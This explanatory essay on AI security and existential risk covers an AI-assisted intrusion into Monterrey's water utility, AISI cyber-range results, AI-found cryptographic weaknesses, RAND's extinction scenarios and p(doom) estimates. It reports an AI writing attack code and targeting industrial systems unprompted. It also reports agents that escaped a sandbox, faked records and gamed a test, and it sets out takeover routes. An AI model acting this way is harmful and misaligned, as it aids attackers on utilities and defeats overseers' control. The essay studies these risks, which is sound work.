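The best-documented case of AI in an attack on a utility took place in January 2026 at the water company of Monterrey, in northern Mexico. An unknown attacker used commercial AI tools, mainly Anthropic's Claude, to plan and carry out large parts of the intrusion. The AI wrote a 17,000-line program and improved it repeatedly during the attack. The industrial cybersecurity firm Dragos published these findings in May. *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a notice from WaterISAC, the water sector's security information-sharing organisation, summarises them.

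While exploring the network, the AI found an interface connected with the plant's industrial systems and marked it as a valuable target, though the attacker had not specifically asked it to look for such systems. The AI recommended trying to log in, then tried, but every attempt failed. The attacker never gained access to the machinery, and Dragos saw no new technique for attacking industrial equipment.

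The AI mostly helped the attacker work faster and know where to look. According to WaterISAC, someone with no demonstrated expertise in industrial systems was trying to reach them within hours of getting into the office network. A specialist would probably have recognised the same interface, but such specialists are rare. In the formula above, the AI raised *N*, by making the attack possible for more people, and may have raised *b*. The case provides no evidence about *c*, because the attack stopped too early.

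The attacker wanted valuable targets, and the AI found one when it focused on the plant without being asked to. This was the ordinary helpfulness it would show any user, not a sign of hostility. The safeguards failed, because they should have stopped a commercial model from helping the attacker at all.

An ordinary login screen was enough to stop the attack in this case, which is mildly reassuring about defence. But other utilities may have weaker passwords, and an attacker who has automated most of the work can try many of them. WaterISAC concludes that AI-enabled attacks are not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated, but that they already make common weaknesses easier and faster to exploit.

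### Tools for controllers, and incidents without a clear cause

In August 2026, US agencies issued an advisory on AI-generated tools aimed at industrial controllers, the small computers that switch pumps and breakers on and off. An attacker would use such a tool at a later stage than the Monterrey attacker reached. Writing one used to require knowledge of equipment that few programmers see, so it matters if AI can now supply it.

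A program written to attack a controller may not work on one. The same model of controller can run a fountain or a chlorine pump, and an attacker who doesn't know how a plant is wired may only cause a harmless fault. Judging how dangerous these tools are requires knowing whether anyone has used them against a working plant, what the equipment did, and whether the attacker could have done the same without AI.

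The July intrusions into water systems in Minnesota, the shutdown of a British power plant and the November outages in the United States require similar care. Each is evidence about AI only to the extent that investigators have established that an attacker used it or that an AI system failed. Many attackers have AI tools in 2026, but that doesn't show that either happened in a particular incident.

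In some cases, investigators may never be able to determine whether AI was involved. They can tell from a victim's records what a program did, but seldom whether a person or a model wrote it. The absence of an official finding is therefore weak evidence that AI played no part. Still, failing to rule out AI is not enough reason to count an unexplained outage as an AI attack.

### A simulated attack with 32 steps

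Because real cases are few and incomplete, the UK's AI Security Institute also tests models on *cyber ranges*, artificial networks built for practice attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished in two of ten. By May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten. It was also the first model to complete a separate range that imitates an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts.

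These results show that the best models can link many stages of an attack without a person guiding each one, which is much more than the AI did in Monterrey. The industrial result is particularly important because an attack on a real plant would need the same kind of skill.

Unlike a defended utility, these ranges had no staff watching for intruders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. The designers had also made sure that a route to the target existed, whereas a well-run plant may not have one.

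Defenders, who are missing from the range, could greatly reduce a model's success rate. If a real utility had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the intruder at each step, the chance of getting through all 32 steps unnoticed would be 0.95³², or about 19%. A model that finishes 30% of its attempts on the range would then succeed about 6% of the time, but someone who attacked 50 such utilities would still expect to get into about three. The 5% is invented, and a small town's water company with one part-time technician may have a far lower chance of noticing an intruder.

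### What public-key encryption protects

Attackers would need far fewer steps if they could read protected messages or impersonate trusted computers. *Encryption* normally prevents them from reading messages by scrambling the information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Older encryption requires both sides to share a secret key in advance, which is impractical for strangers on the internet. *Public-key* encryption solves this with two keys, a public one that anyone can use to lock a message and a private one that unlocks it.

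A small example shows how RSA, the best-known public-key system, works. Suppose a bank publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. To send the bank the number 4, a customer raises 4 to the power 3, which gives 64, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 31. The bank raises 31 to the power 7, divides by 33, and gets the remainder 4. An eavesdropper who sees the 31 needs the secret 7 to decode it, and can calculate the 7 by factoring 33 into 3 × 11.

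Small numbers such as 33 are easy to factor, but a common size of RSA key uses a 617-digit number. No publicly known method can factor a well-chosen number of that size in a useful time on present computers. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much web traffic with shorter keys, relies on a different problem that is also easy in one direction and hard in the other. Nobody has proved that either problem must be hard. *Tech giants join U.S. in urgent encryption warning* (Sabin and Olson, 2026) explains that people trust most modern encryption simply because decades of attempts to break it have failed. A new mathematical idea could break such encryption without anyone hacking into a computer, so AI's mathematical skill matters here.

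Private keys also produce *digital signatures*, which prove who sent something and that nobody has altered it. For a utility, signatures may matter more than secrecy, because an attacker who could forge the manufacturer's signature might get a controller to install a malicious update, while one who read last year's pump readings would learn little. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* describes the same two risks for identity documents, where an attacker might read stored data or forge a passport that passes every check.

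Cryptographers have long expected that quantum computers, which use the physics of very small particles to do certain calculations much faster, will break RSA and elliptic curves. The machines built so far are too small to do this. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *post-quantum* standards, based on other mathematical problems, to replace both systems before larger machines can break them.

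### Anthropic's attack on lattices

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released four papers on *lattice* cryptography, the mathematics behind two of those new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Unreleased Claude models found the results. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, the main result is a method for quantum computers that is *asymptotically* faster than earlier ones, which means it is faster once the keys are large enough. At the key sizes people use, it is much slower.

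A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose the old attack takes 2ⁿ steps on a key of size *n*, and the new one takes 2^(1000 + *n*/2). For a key of size 200, the old attack needs 2²⁰⁰ steps and the new one needs 2¹¹⁰⁰, so the new one is far slower. It is faster only when *n* is above 2,000.

The attack that Anthropic's AI found on quantum-resistant encryption is theoretical and impractical. Independent researchers told NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that it would require a quantum computer with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits. That number has 302 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe is usually estimated to have about 80. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, called the scale "galactic", according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant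 encryption* (2026). Anthropic had shown the work to several of the panel's members in advance.

The result still matters to cryptographers because it shows that the security of these schemes would grow more slowly with key size than they had believed. The panel expects others to improve the attack soon but doesn't know whether improvements could ever threaten the actual standards. Anthropic said it was somewhat less confident in the mathematics behind the standards over the long run, though the other three papers made it more confident in a slower alternative. In July the company had reported that Claude Mythos Preview found better attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, though neither attack affected systems in use.

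Together, these results are good evidence that AI can contribute to serious cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes, but they provide no evidence that it can break the codes protecting a bank or a power grid.

### The warnings of 2 and 3 December

Two days after the lattice papers, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American secrets, said that leading AI companies had reported "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". It called the threat "significant" and told operators of the country's most sensitive classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

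The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, they still expect such capabilities to spread, including to criminals. The agencies call today's leading models "super intelligence", a much looser use of the word than Hawking's.

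Late that evening Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle published a statement supporting the government's advice. (Biometric Update also lists Meta.) "Yes, we were briefed on something," wrote Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic. "Yes, it's a big deal."

In *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears*, published by The Korea Times, Reuters could not reconcile the NSA's description of the threat as "significant" with the calmer joint statement. The two are less contradictory than they look, because a threat can be significant without being both immediate and widespread. It may matter only in three years, or it may already matter but only for a few valuable targets. The agencies did not explain this. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic-curve signatures, meanwhile fell to a two-year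 low.

On 3 December, after assessing Anthropic's published research, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned move to these standards, starting with critical systems. It also said that estimates of how long the older methods would remain adequate needed to be re-examined. British and German authorities saw no immediate threat.

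### Disclosure and rumour

For a few days it was unclear whether the government was referring to the lattice papers. On 5 December (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic confirm their models found weaknesses in the internet's encryption*), OpenAI and Anthropic said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers. They are in the mathematics itself and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, but withheld the methods and the exact dates of discovery.

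Rumour had gone much further. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* traces part of it to Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert at the University of Texas. On 24 November he wrote in a blog comment that he had heard many rumours of a fast method for factoring, though he didn't know how much to believe them. He later crossed the comment out. On 28 November an app developer posted that an AI company had reportedly cracked 2,048-bit RSA, and Elon Musk replied that he had heard this from a few people.

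| Claim | Support by 5 December |
|---|---|
| Claude found a new theoretical attack on lattices | Anthropic published it, and outside cryptographers reviewed it |
| AI found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | OpenAI, Anthropic and US agencies confirmed it |
| The weaknesses affect RSA or elliptic curves | Prince told people to assume so; the agencies named no algorithm |
| An AI company can break 2,048-bit RSA | Rumour only |

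The third claim is plausible, because RSA and elliptic curves are the main systems that the post-quantum standards replace, and the companies said that those standards rely on different mathematics without the same weaknesses. But a real weakness may be impractical to exploit. An attack that needed a thousandth of the work of the best known one would be a major discovery, and could still take longer than the age of the universe.

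One detail in the NSA's guidance counts against the last claim. According to Matishak and Martin, the agency suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet move. Larger keys would hardly help if the companies had found a fast way to factor. If a method's running time grew with the cube of the key's length, for example, going from 2,048 to 3,072 bits would multiply the attacker's work by only about 3.4. This evidence isn't decisive, because the NSA might repeat existing advice to avoid revealing what it knows. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, also found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

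Outsiders can check very little of this. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Christopher Soghoian (2026), a specialist in privacy and security, complains that the public has to rely on "breadcrumbs". As he understands it, the researchers who know the details are sworn to secrecy. The secrecy is sensible if the weaknesses are serious, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how serious they are. AI companies have an interest in making their models sound powerful, but that is a weaker objection than usual here because the agencies assessed the findings with the companies, and Cloudflare and Apple have no frontier model to promote.

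### Why an attack years away can matter now

The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Cryptographers use a simple rule to decide when this matters. If data must stay secret for *x* years, the move to new encryption takes *y* years, and a practical attack arrives in *z* years, then some secrets will come out too early whenever

*x* + *y* > *z*.

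If a hospital must keep its data secret for 20 years and needs 5 years to upgrade its encryption, that data is at risk if an attack that can break the encryption is less than 25 years away. A command to a pump needs no secrecy once the pump has obeyed it, so a utility mainly needs to finish upgrading before such an attack is possible. But upgrading can take a utility a very long time. Some of its equipment stays in place for decades, and a device built to recognise only one kind of digital signature may need replacing to support another.

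Deadlines for moving to post-quantum cryptography vary widely. OpenAI and Anthropic now intend to move their systems by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. In June 2026, the White House's budget director ordered the federal government to move faster (Vought, 2026, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Matishak and Martin report that agencies have until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems, while *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives 2030 as the final date. Britain advises organisations to complete their early migration by January 2031.

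Most of these schedules were set when the expected danger was a large quantum computer. Keeping the new findings secret gives defenders time only until someone else discovers the same weaknesses. Two companies made such discoveries separately within a few months, which suggests that others could too, perhaps before long with models that anyone can download. If the weaknesses prove usable, a 2030 deadline is therefore late.

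### AI on the side of the defenders

The encryption case is also the clearest example so far of AI helping defence. As far as the public record shows, the companies found the weaknesses before any attacker did and told the government, and the replacement standards already existed. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR that people with the best AI models "should be encouraged" to try to break cryptography, because it becomes trustworthy only by surviving such attempts.

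The same approach works for ordinary software. A model that can find a flaw in a water company's control program can find it for the company or for an attacker. The company has some advantages because it can give the model its source code and network plans and test everything without hiding. Developers can add to these advantages by giving defenders access first, as Anthropic does by restricting Mythos to vetted organisations. This protection lasts only until comparable models become widely available or someone steals Mythos. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* mentions the related danger that thieves could take new code-breaking methods from AI companies.

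Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it, and attackers often have the advantage over those making repairs. About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, according to the chief technology officer of the country's cybersecurity agency. This was relatively easy to achieve because a few companies that make browsers and run large networks can upgrade millions of users at once. The figure probably covers mainly the secrecy of web connections, not the signatures that a utility's controllers rely on.

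Nobody can upgrade thousands of pumps and substations that way. Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor told Otto that the challenge will be greatest for critical infrastructure and other organisations short of money and staff. The NSA advises operators to isolate equipment they can't fix immediately and watch it closely.

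## Whether the harm could reach the scale of a catastrophe

If attackers cut off a city's water for a week, the city would face a serious emergency but not a catastrophe, because most people would survive and the pumps would eventually start again. Extinction would be far worse, because nobody anywhere would survive. AI agents have broken into software companies, and a person using an AI tool has tried to get past a water company's login screen and failed. These incidents provide only a small part of the argument needed to show that AI could end the human race.

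### RAND's three scenarios

RAND's 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examined in detail whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of three tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they didn't count disasters that left survivors.

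The RAND team first considered nuclear war. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), it looked at three ways AI might cause a launch. A government could give AI a part in the decision, AI could deceive officials with propaganda or false technical data, or AI could take control of weapons systems through computer networks. But even if an AI fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive. There are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Vermeer still calls such a war "cataclysmic".

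RAND found engineered pathogens harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. But isolated communities would cut themselves off, so the AI would have to find and kill them separately, after most of the people who keep power stations and data centres running had died. RAND could not rule this scenario out or establish that it was likely.

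The last scenario was deliberate warming of the planet. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic the world makes each year, could leave nowhere habitable. RAND called this "a true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of its own hypothesis. The main obstacle is running a huge chemical industry without inspectors noticing or governments stopping it. The team was also unsure what AI would contribute, since a determined government might do the same without it.

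An attacker could combine these methods. A pathogen would not need to be as lethal if nuclear weapons then destroyed the places where survivors gathered, and a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction in any of these ways. Present-day systems have shown parts of two of them:

| What the AI would need | Nearest evidence by December 2026 |
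|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | None. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a test score |
| Control of the necessary physical systems | A model completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts |
| The ability to persuade people to help, and to avoid detection | AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations; agents faked records of their actions, but crudely |
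| The ability to keep operating without people | None |

The last requirement is probably the hardest to meet, because computers depend on miners, chip factories, power stations and repair crews. General-purpose robots could change this, but only if they did almost all of that work. The first requirement is easier to meet than it looks, since a person could supply the objective. Vermeer also thinks it plausible that someone will build an AI that meets all four requirements, perhaps by accident.

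He is more confident that extinction could not happen by accident in any of the three scenarios. This seems to contradict Hawking, whose engineer floods the anthill without wanting to kill any ants. The disagreement comes from different assumptions about how much power people still have. RAND assumes that people will notice the danger and fight back, so only a deliberate and well-hidden effort could succeed, while the ants in Hawking's story can't do anything about the dam. The obstacles RAND describes are therefore good evidence about how hard it would be to kill everyone today, but much weaker evidence about what would happen after people had lost control.

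### Taking control before killing anyone

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, mainly objects that an AI could take control without first killing everyone. Conquerors rarely kill everybody in the territory they want. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population of nine million, and the Netherlands surrendered. If an AI could take control with so few deaths, it would have unlimited time to do whatever it liked to the survivors. The Observatory also objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI should limit itself to three methods.

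The general point is right, and it is why counting survivors can't settle the question of existential risk. But the example is misleading. The Dutch surrendered to a large army that had already overrun much of the country, so conquering them took more than the bombing. They also expected to survive the occupation, which ended five years later. An AI would first need an equivalent of that army, and would then have to make its control permanent.

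One reader of the reply reasonably asked for a concrete example of a method that RAND had missed. It may be true that a superintelligence would think of something no human can imagine, but nobody can test that claim or estimate its probability. RAND's list is specific, but the failure of three methods is little evidence about a fourth.

Vermeer's practical recommendations don't depend on who is right. He wants fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases and better surveillance of epidemics, which would help whether the threat came from an AI, a government or a natural virus. He also supports research on AI safety. He opposes halting AI development because people care about its benefits, but this is his value judgement rather than a finding of the study.

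### What is evidence and what is conjecture

RAND studied only extinction and worked backwards from it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, by Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki, works forwards from an initial failure to three possible final outcomes: the death of every human, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. The third would not require a disaster, because people could remain numerous and prosperous while the institutions through which they might change course decayed.

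A faulty AI system would have to get past several barriers to cause any of these outcomes. In one scenario, developers fail to give the system the goals they intended, tests miss the problem, the limits on the system fail, and the responsible organisations let it operate anyway. People then fail to stop it, and the survivors fail to recover. The order can vary, and some routes skip steps. For example, a terrorist could use an AI that does exactly what he asks, so the first failure wouldn't be needed.

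The Sienickis did no experiments, and they decline to estimate a probability. They rely partly on well-established findings from other researchers: AI agents can use tools and carry out long series of actions, systems with badly specified objectives do things nobody wanted, and failures can spread through networks that depend on each other. Their account of how such failures would become permanent is entirely conceptual, and they distinguish it from the established findings themselves.

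The attack on Hugging Face closely fits the first part of their sequence. OpenAI's training had rewarded cheating, the sandbox failed to contain the agents, and staff saw an alert but let the tests go on. The sequence stopped when people blocked the agents' access, and Hugging Face is still in business. There is now evidence that several barriers can fail together, but none about the barriers that would matter most in a disaster that threatened a whole society.

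Researchers could still measure parts of the problem. Suppose drills showed that a company detects 90% of dangerous behaviour by its agents in time to act, and that its response then works in 90% of cases. The company would stop 81% of incidents. These figures would be useful for comparing companies, but little help in judging whether a country could recover from a disaster that had destroyed its power supply and hospitals and killed the people who know how to repair them.

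The Sienickis also set out how the probabilities fit together. If *C* is a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation and *E* is any of the three permanent outcomes, then

P(*E*) = P(*C*) × P(*E* given *C*) + P(*E* without *C*).

In an invented example, a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and a 5% chance of being permanent if it does, so the risk of a permanent catastrophe is 0.5%. A further 2% chance that people gradually and permanently lose influence without any catastrophe brings the total existential risk to 2.5%, most of it from a route that RAND did not examine. Someone can therefore accept all of RAND's findings and still consider the existential risk high.

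They also show why catastrophic and existential risks need separate answers. In this example, a catastrophe is four times as likely as a permanent outcome of any kind, so a government that prepared only for extinction would neglect most of the danger to people now alive.

### How much AI helps a novice in the laboratory

Engineered disease is the route to mass death that RAND could not rule out, and it does not require an AI with goals of its own, because a person might use AI to make up for skills they lack. Language models do very well on written biology tests, but laboratory work also depends on manual skill and on noticing when something looks wrong. Until 2026 there was little evidence about whether the models' written knowledge carries over to laboratory work.

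*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked with a harmless virus on tasks that imitate making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the rest had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, and nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks.

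Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be chance, and it doesn't suggest that AI gave beginners the skills of virologists. Participants with AI reported finding it less useful as the weeks went on. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

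The rest of the results are less reassuring. When the task was to keep human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand, and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have cut people's chances of success by about a quarter or more than doubled them.

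So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% of participants with AI and 12% of those without it to succeed. Both predictions were much too high, which suggests that even informed people underestimate how hard this work is for beginners.

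The trial does not measure the danger of a real attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did the tasks separately, both of which made their work easier than an attacker's. But they could not study at home or ask anyone for help. They were also novices, and trained biologists may gain more from AI because they can tell good answers from bad ones.

The trial's largest limitation is its date. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help towards biological weapons. Participants in the trial used one of these models, Claude Opus 4. The companies' tests left the risk uncertain, so their caution is compatible with the trial's weak result.

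Models have improved a great deal since then. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card, or safety assessment, for Claude Mythos 5 that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is a company's assessment of its own product, and it concerns a different group from the students in the trial. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The best experiment on novices is therefore reassuring about AI that is more than a year out of date, and no public experiment supports the current warning about skilled groups.

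### What expert probabilities measure

Where evidence is lacking, people often give a *p(doom)*, their estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for calculating it and that people mean different things by "doom", from extinction to a permanent loss of power. We can check a weather forecaster's predictions of a 30% chance of rain by seeing whether it rains on about 30% of those days. Nobody can check an estimate of human extinction this way, so p(doom) measures only how confident a person is.

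*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe ranging from 0% (Yann LeCun) to about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky). Journalists ask these people because their views are strong, so surveys of less famous researchers are more informative.

The largest survey comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has questioned thousands of people who publish at leading AI conferences. Roughly 40% gave more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. In the 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. AI Impacts asked other respondents how likely the same outcome was to result from a failure to control AI, and their median was 10%. The two medians can't both be right, because a failure of control is only one way AI could cause the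 outcome and so can't be more likely to cause it than AI as a whole. Many respondents evidently had no settled estimate and gave a number that depended on the question's wording.

Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, give much lower figures. The Forecasting Research Institute brought them together with subject experts in a tournament in 2022. The medians for events before 2100 were:

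| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| Human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

Both groups considered a catastrophe several times as likely as extinction, which agrees with RAND's finding that killing most people is much easier than killing everyone. Their estimates of each risk differed by a factor of six to eight. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and it is uncertain how well that skill extends to forecasts for 2100. They also expected AI to progress more slowly than it has. Their median date for a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and AI achieved it in 2025. The AI experts expected 2030, which was closer, but people who choose to study a danger may be the most inclined to believe in it.

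In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers and found two clusters of opinion. People in one cluster saw AI as a tool and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own and that someone can always switch them off. People in the other saw it as an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. On the claim that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, academics averaged 2.93 out of 5 and safety researchers averaged 1.29.

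The least worried respondents also knew least about the arguments for worry. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, a thesis Bostrom named. Field suggests that explaining the arguments better would help. But familiarity may be as much a result of concern as a cause, since people who find the subject silly are unlikely to read about it. Field emailed 1,090 people and only about 10% replied. Most of the safety researchers came from a single AI safety fellowship programme, so the sizes of the groups are poor evidence of how common each view is.

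Two of his results are easier to interpret. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements. Those views are consistent if they see safety research as insurance.

### A chain of four probabilities

Breaking the question into steps can expose where people disagree. *AI Survival Stories*, a paper by philosophers, starts from the argument that AI will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. It describes four ways in which people might survive:

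1. A technical obstacle prevents AI from becoming that powerful.
2. Governments ban the research that would make it so.
3. Powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity.
4. People can reliably detect dangerous systems and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If *a* is the chance that no technical obstacle appears, *b* the chance that no ban works given that there is no obstacle, and so on, then

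p(doom) = *a* × *b* × *c* × *d*.

Someone who gives each protection an even chance of failing gets 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Small changes in the inputs have a large effect on the answer:

| Chance that each protection fails | p(doom) |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.8% |
| 40% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 60% | 13% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 90% | 66% |

Two people who choose 40% and 60% for every step disagree only slightly about each one, and neither could prove the other wrong, but the second person's final answer is five times the first's. This table covers most of the range between superforecasters and pessimists without anyone holding an absurd view about any step.

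The calculation is correct only if each figure takes the earlier failures into account, and people often forget this. Imagine that the world is equally likely to be cautious or reckless. In the cautious world each protection fails 10% of the time. In the reckless world companies race each other, governments don't want to fall behind, and each protection fails 90% of the time. Averaged over both worlds, each protection fails half the time, and multiplying four halves gives 6% again. But the right answer is

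½ × 0.9⁴ + ½ × 0.1⁴ ≈ 33%.

The chance is more than five times as high because the failures have a common cause. If the first protection fails, the world is probably the reckless one, so the chance that the second fails rises from 50% to 82%. If the second fails too, the chance that the third fails is 89%, and if all three fail, the chance for the fourth is 90%. Safety measures that all rely on the same company's good judgement are an obvious example of protections whose failures could have a common cause.

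Dependence between failures can also lower the risk. If an early failure frightened people into taking the remaining protections seriously, and each of those then failed only 30% of the time, the chance of all four failing would be 0.5 × 0.3³, or about 1.4%. OpenAI briefly paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack. The result may depend more on whether small disasters make people more careful than on any of the four starting figures.

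The number of steps is also a choice. A sceptic who divides the same story into eight steps and gives each an even chance gets 0.4%, without any new evidence. Someone who thinks there are many separate routes to disaster should instead add up the chances of each route, which raises the total. *The Economics of p(doom)* also splits the risk into four probabilities, but it uses values chosen to fit the totals experts had already announced. This makes the experts' views easier to compare but gives no reason to believe any of them.

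A calculation like this is most useful for finding out what two people disagree about. Comparing only 2% with 40% gives them nothing to discuss, but if they see that one of them thinks a ban is hopeless and the other doesn't, they can discuss arms control.

### The international assessments

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired, is the broadest review of the evidence. It was published in February 2026 with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report focuses on risks from the most capable systems and leaves wider concerns, such as human rights and privacy, to other bodies, including the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It makes no policy recommendations. It describes some risks, such as fraud and help with cyberattacks, as already happening, and others as uncertain but potentially severe.

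Loss of control is one of the uncertain harms. In their international report, Bengio and colleagues found that today's systems are not capable of causing it. Stuart Russell says that "significant loss of control events" are already happening, but he uses the term more broadly, to include episodes such as the one at OpenAI, in which people lost control of agents for days and then regained it. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for systems that people have no clear way of bringing back under control, and nothing of that kind has happened.

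The finding also came five months before the Hugging Face attack. The attack does not overturn it, because people stopped the agents once they knew about them. But it makes the finding less reassuring, because the agents had already planned together, got out of their sandbox and operated unnoticed. A system would need to do all three to escape control permanently.

Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become more likely to recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so a dangerous ability could go undetected until after release. Passing the same test is therefore weaker evidence that a model is safe than it was a few years ago.

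Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before the evidence is in may commit themselves to measures that don't work and are hard to remove, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may come first. Laboratory trials are slow, and Hong and colleagues published theirs six months after it ended, when newer models had replaced the ones they tested. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically, so nobody can say how long a finding about what AI couldn't do in February 2026 will remain true.
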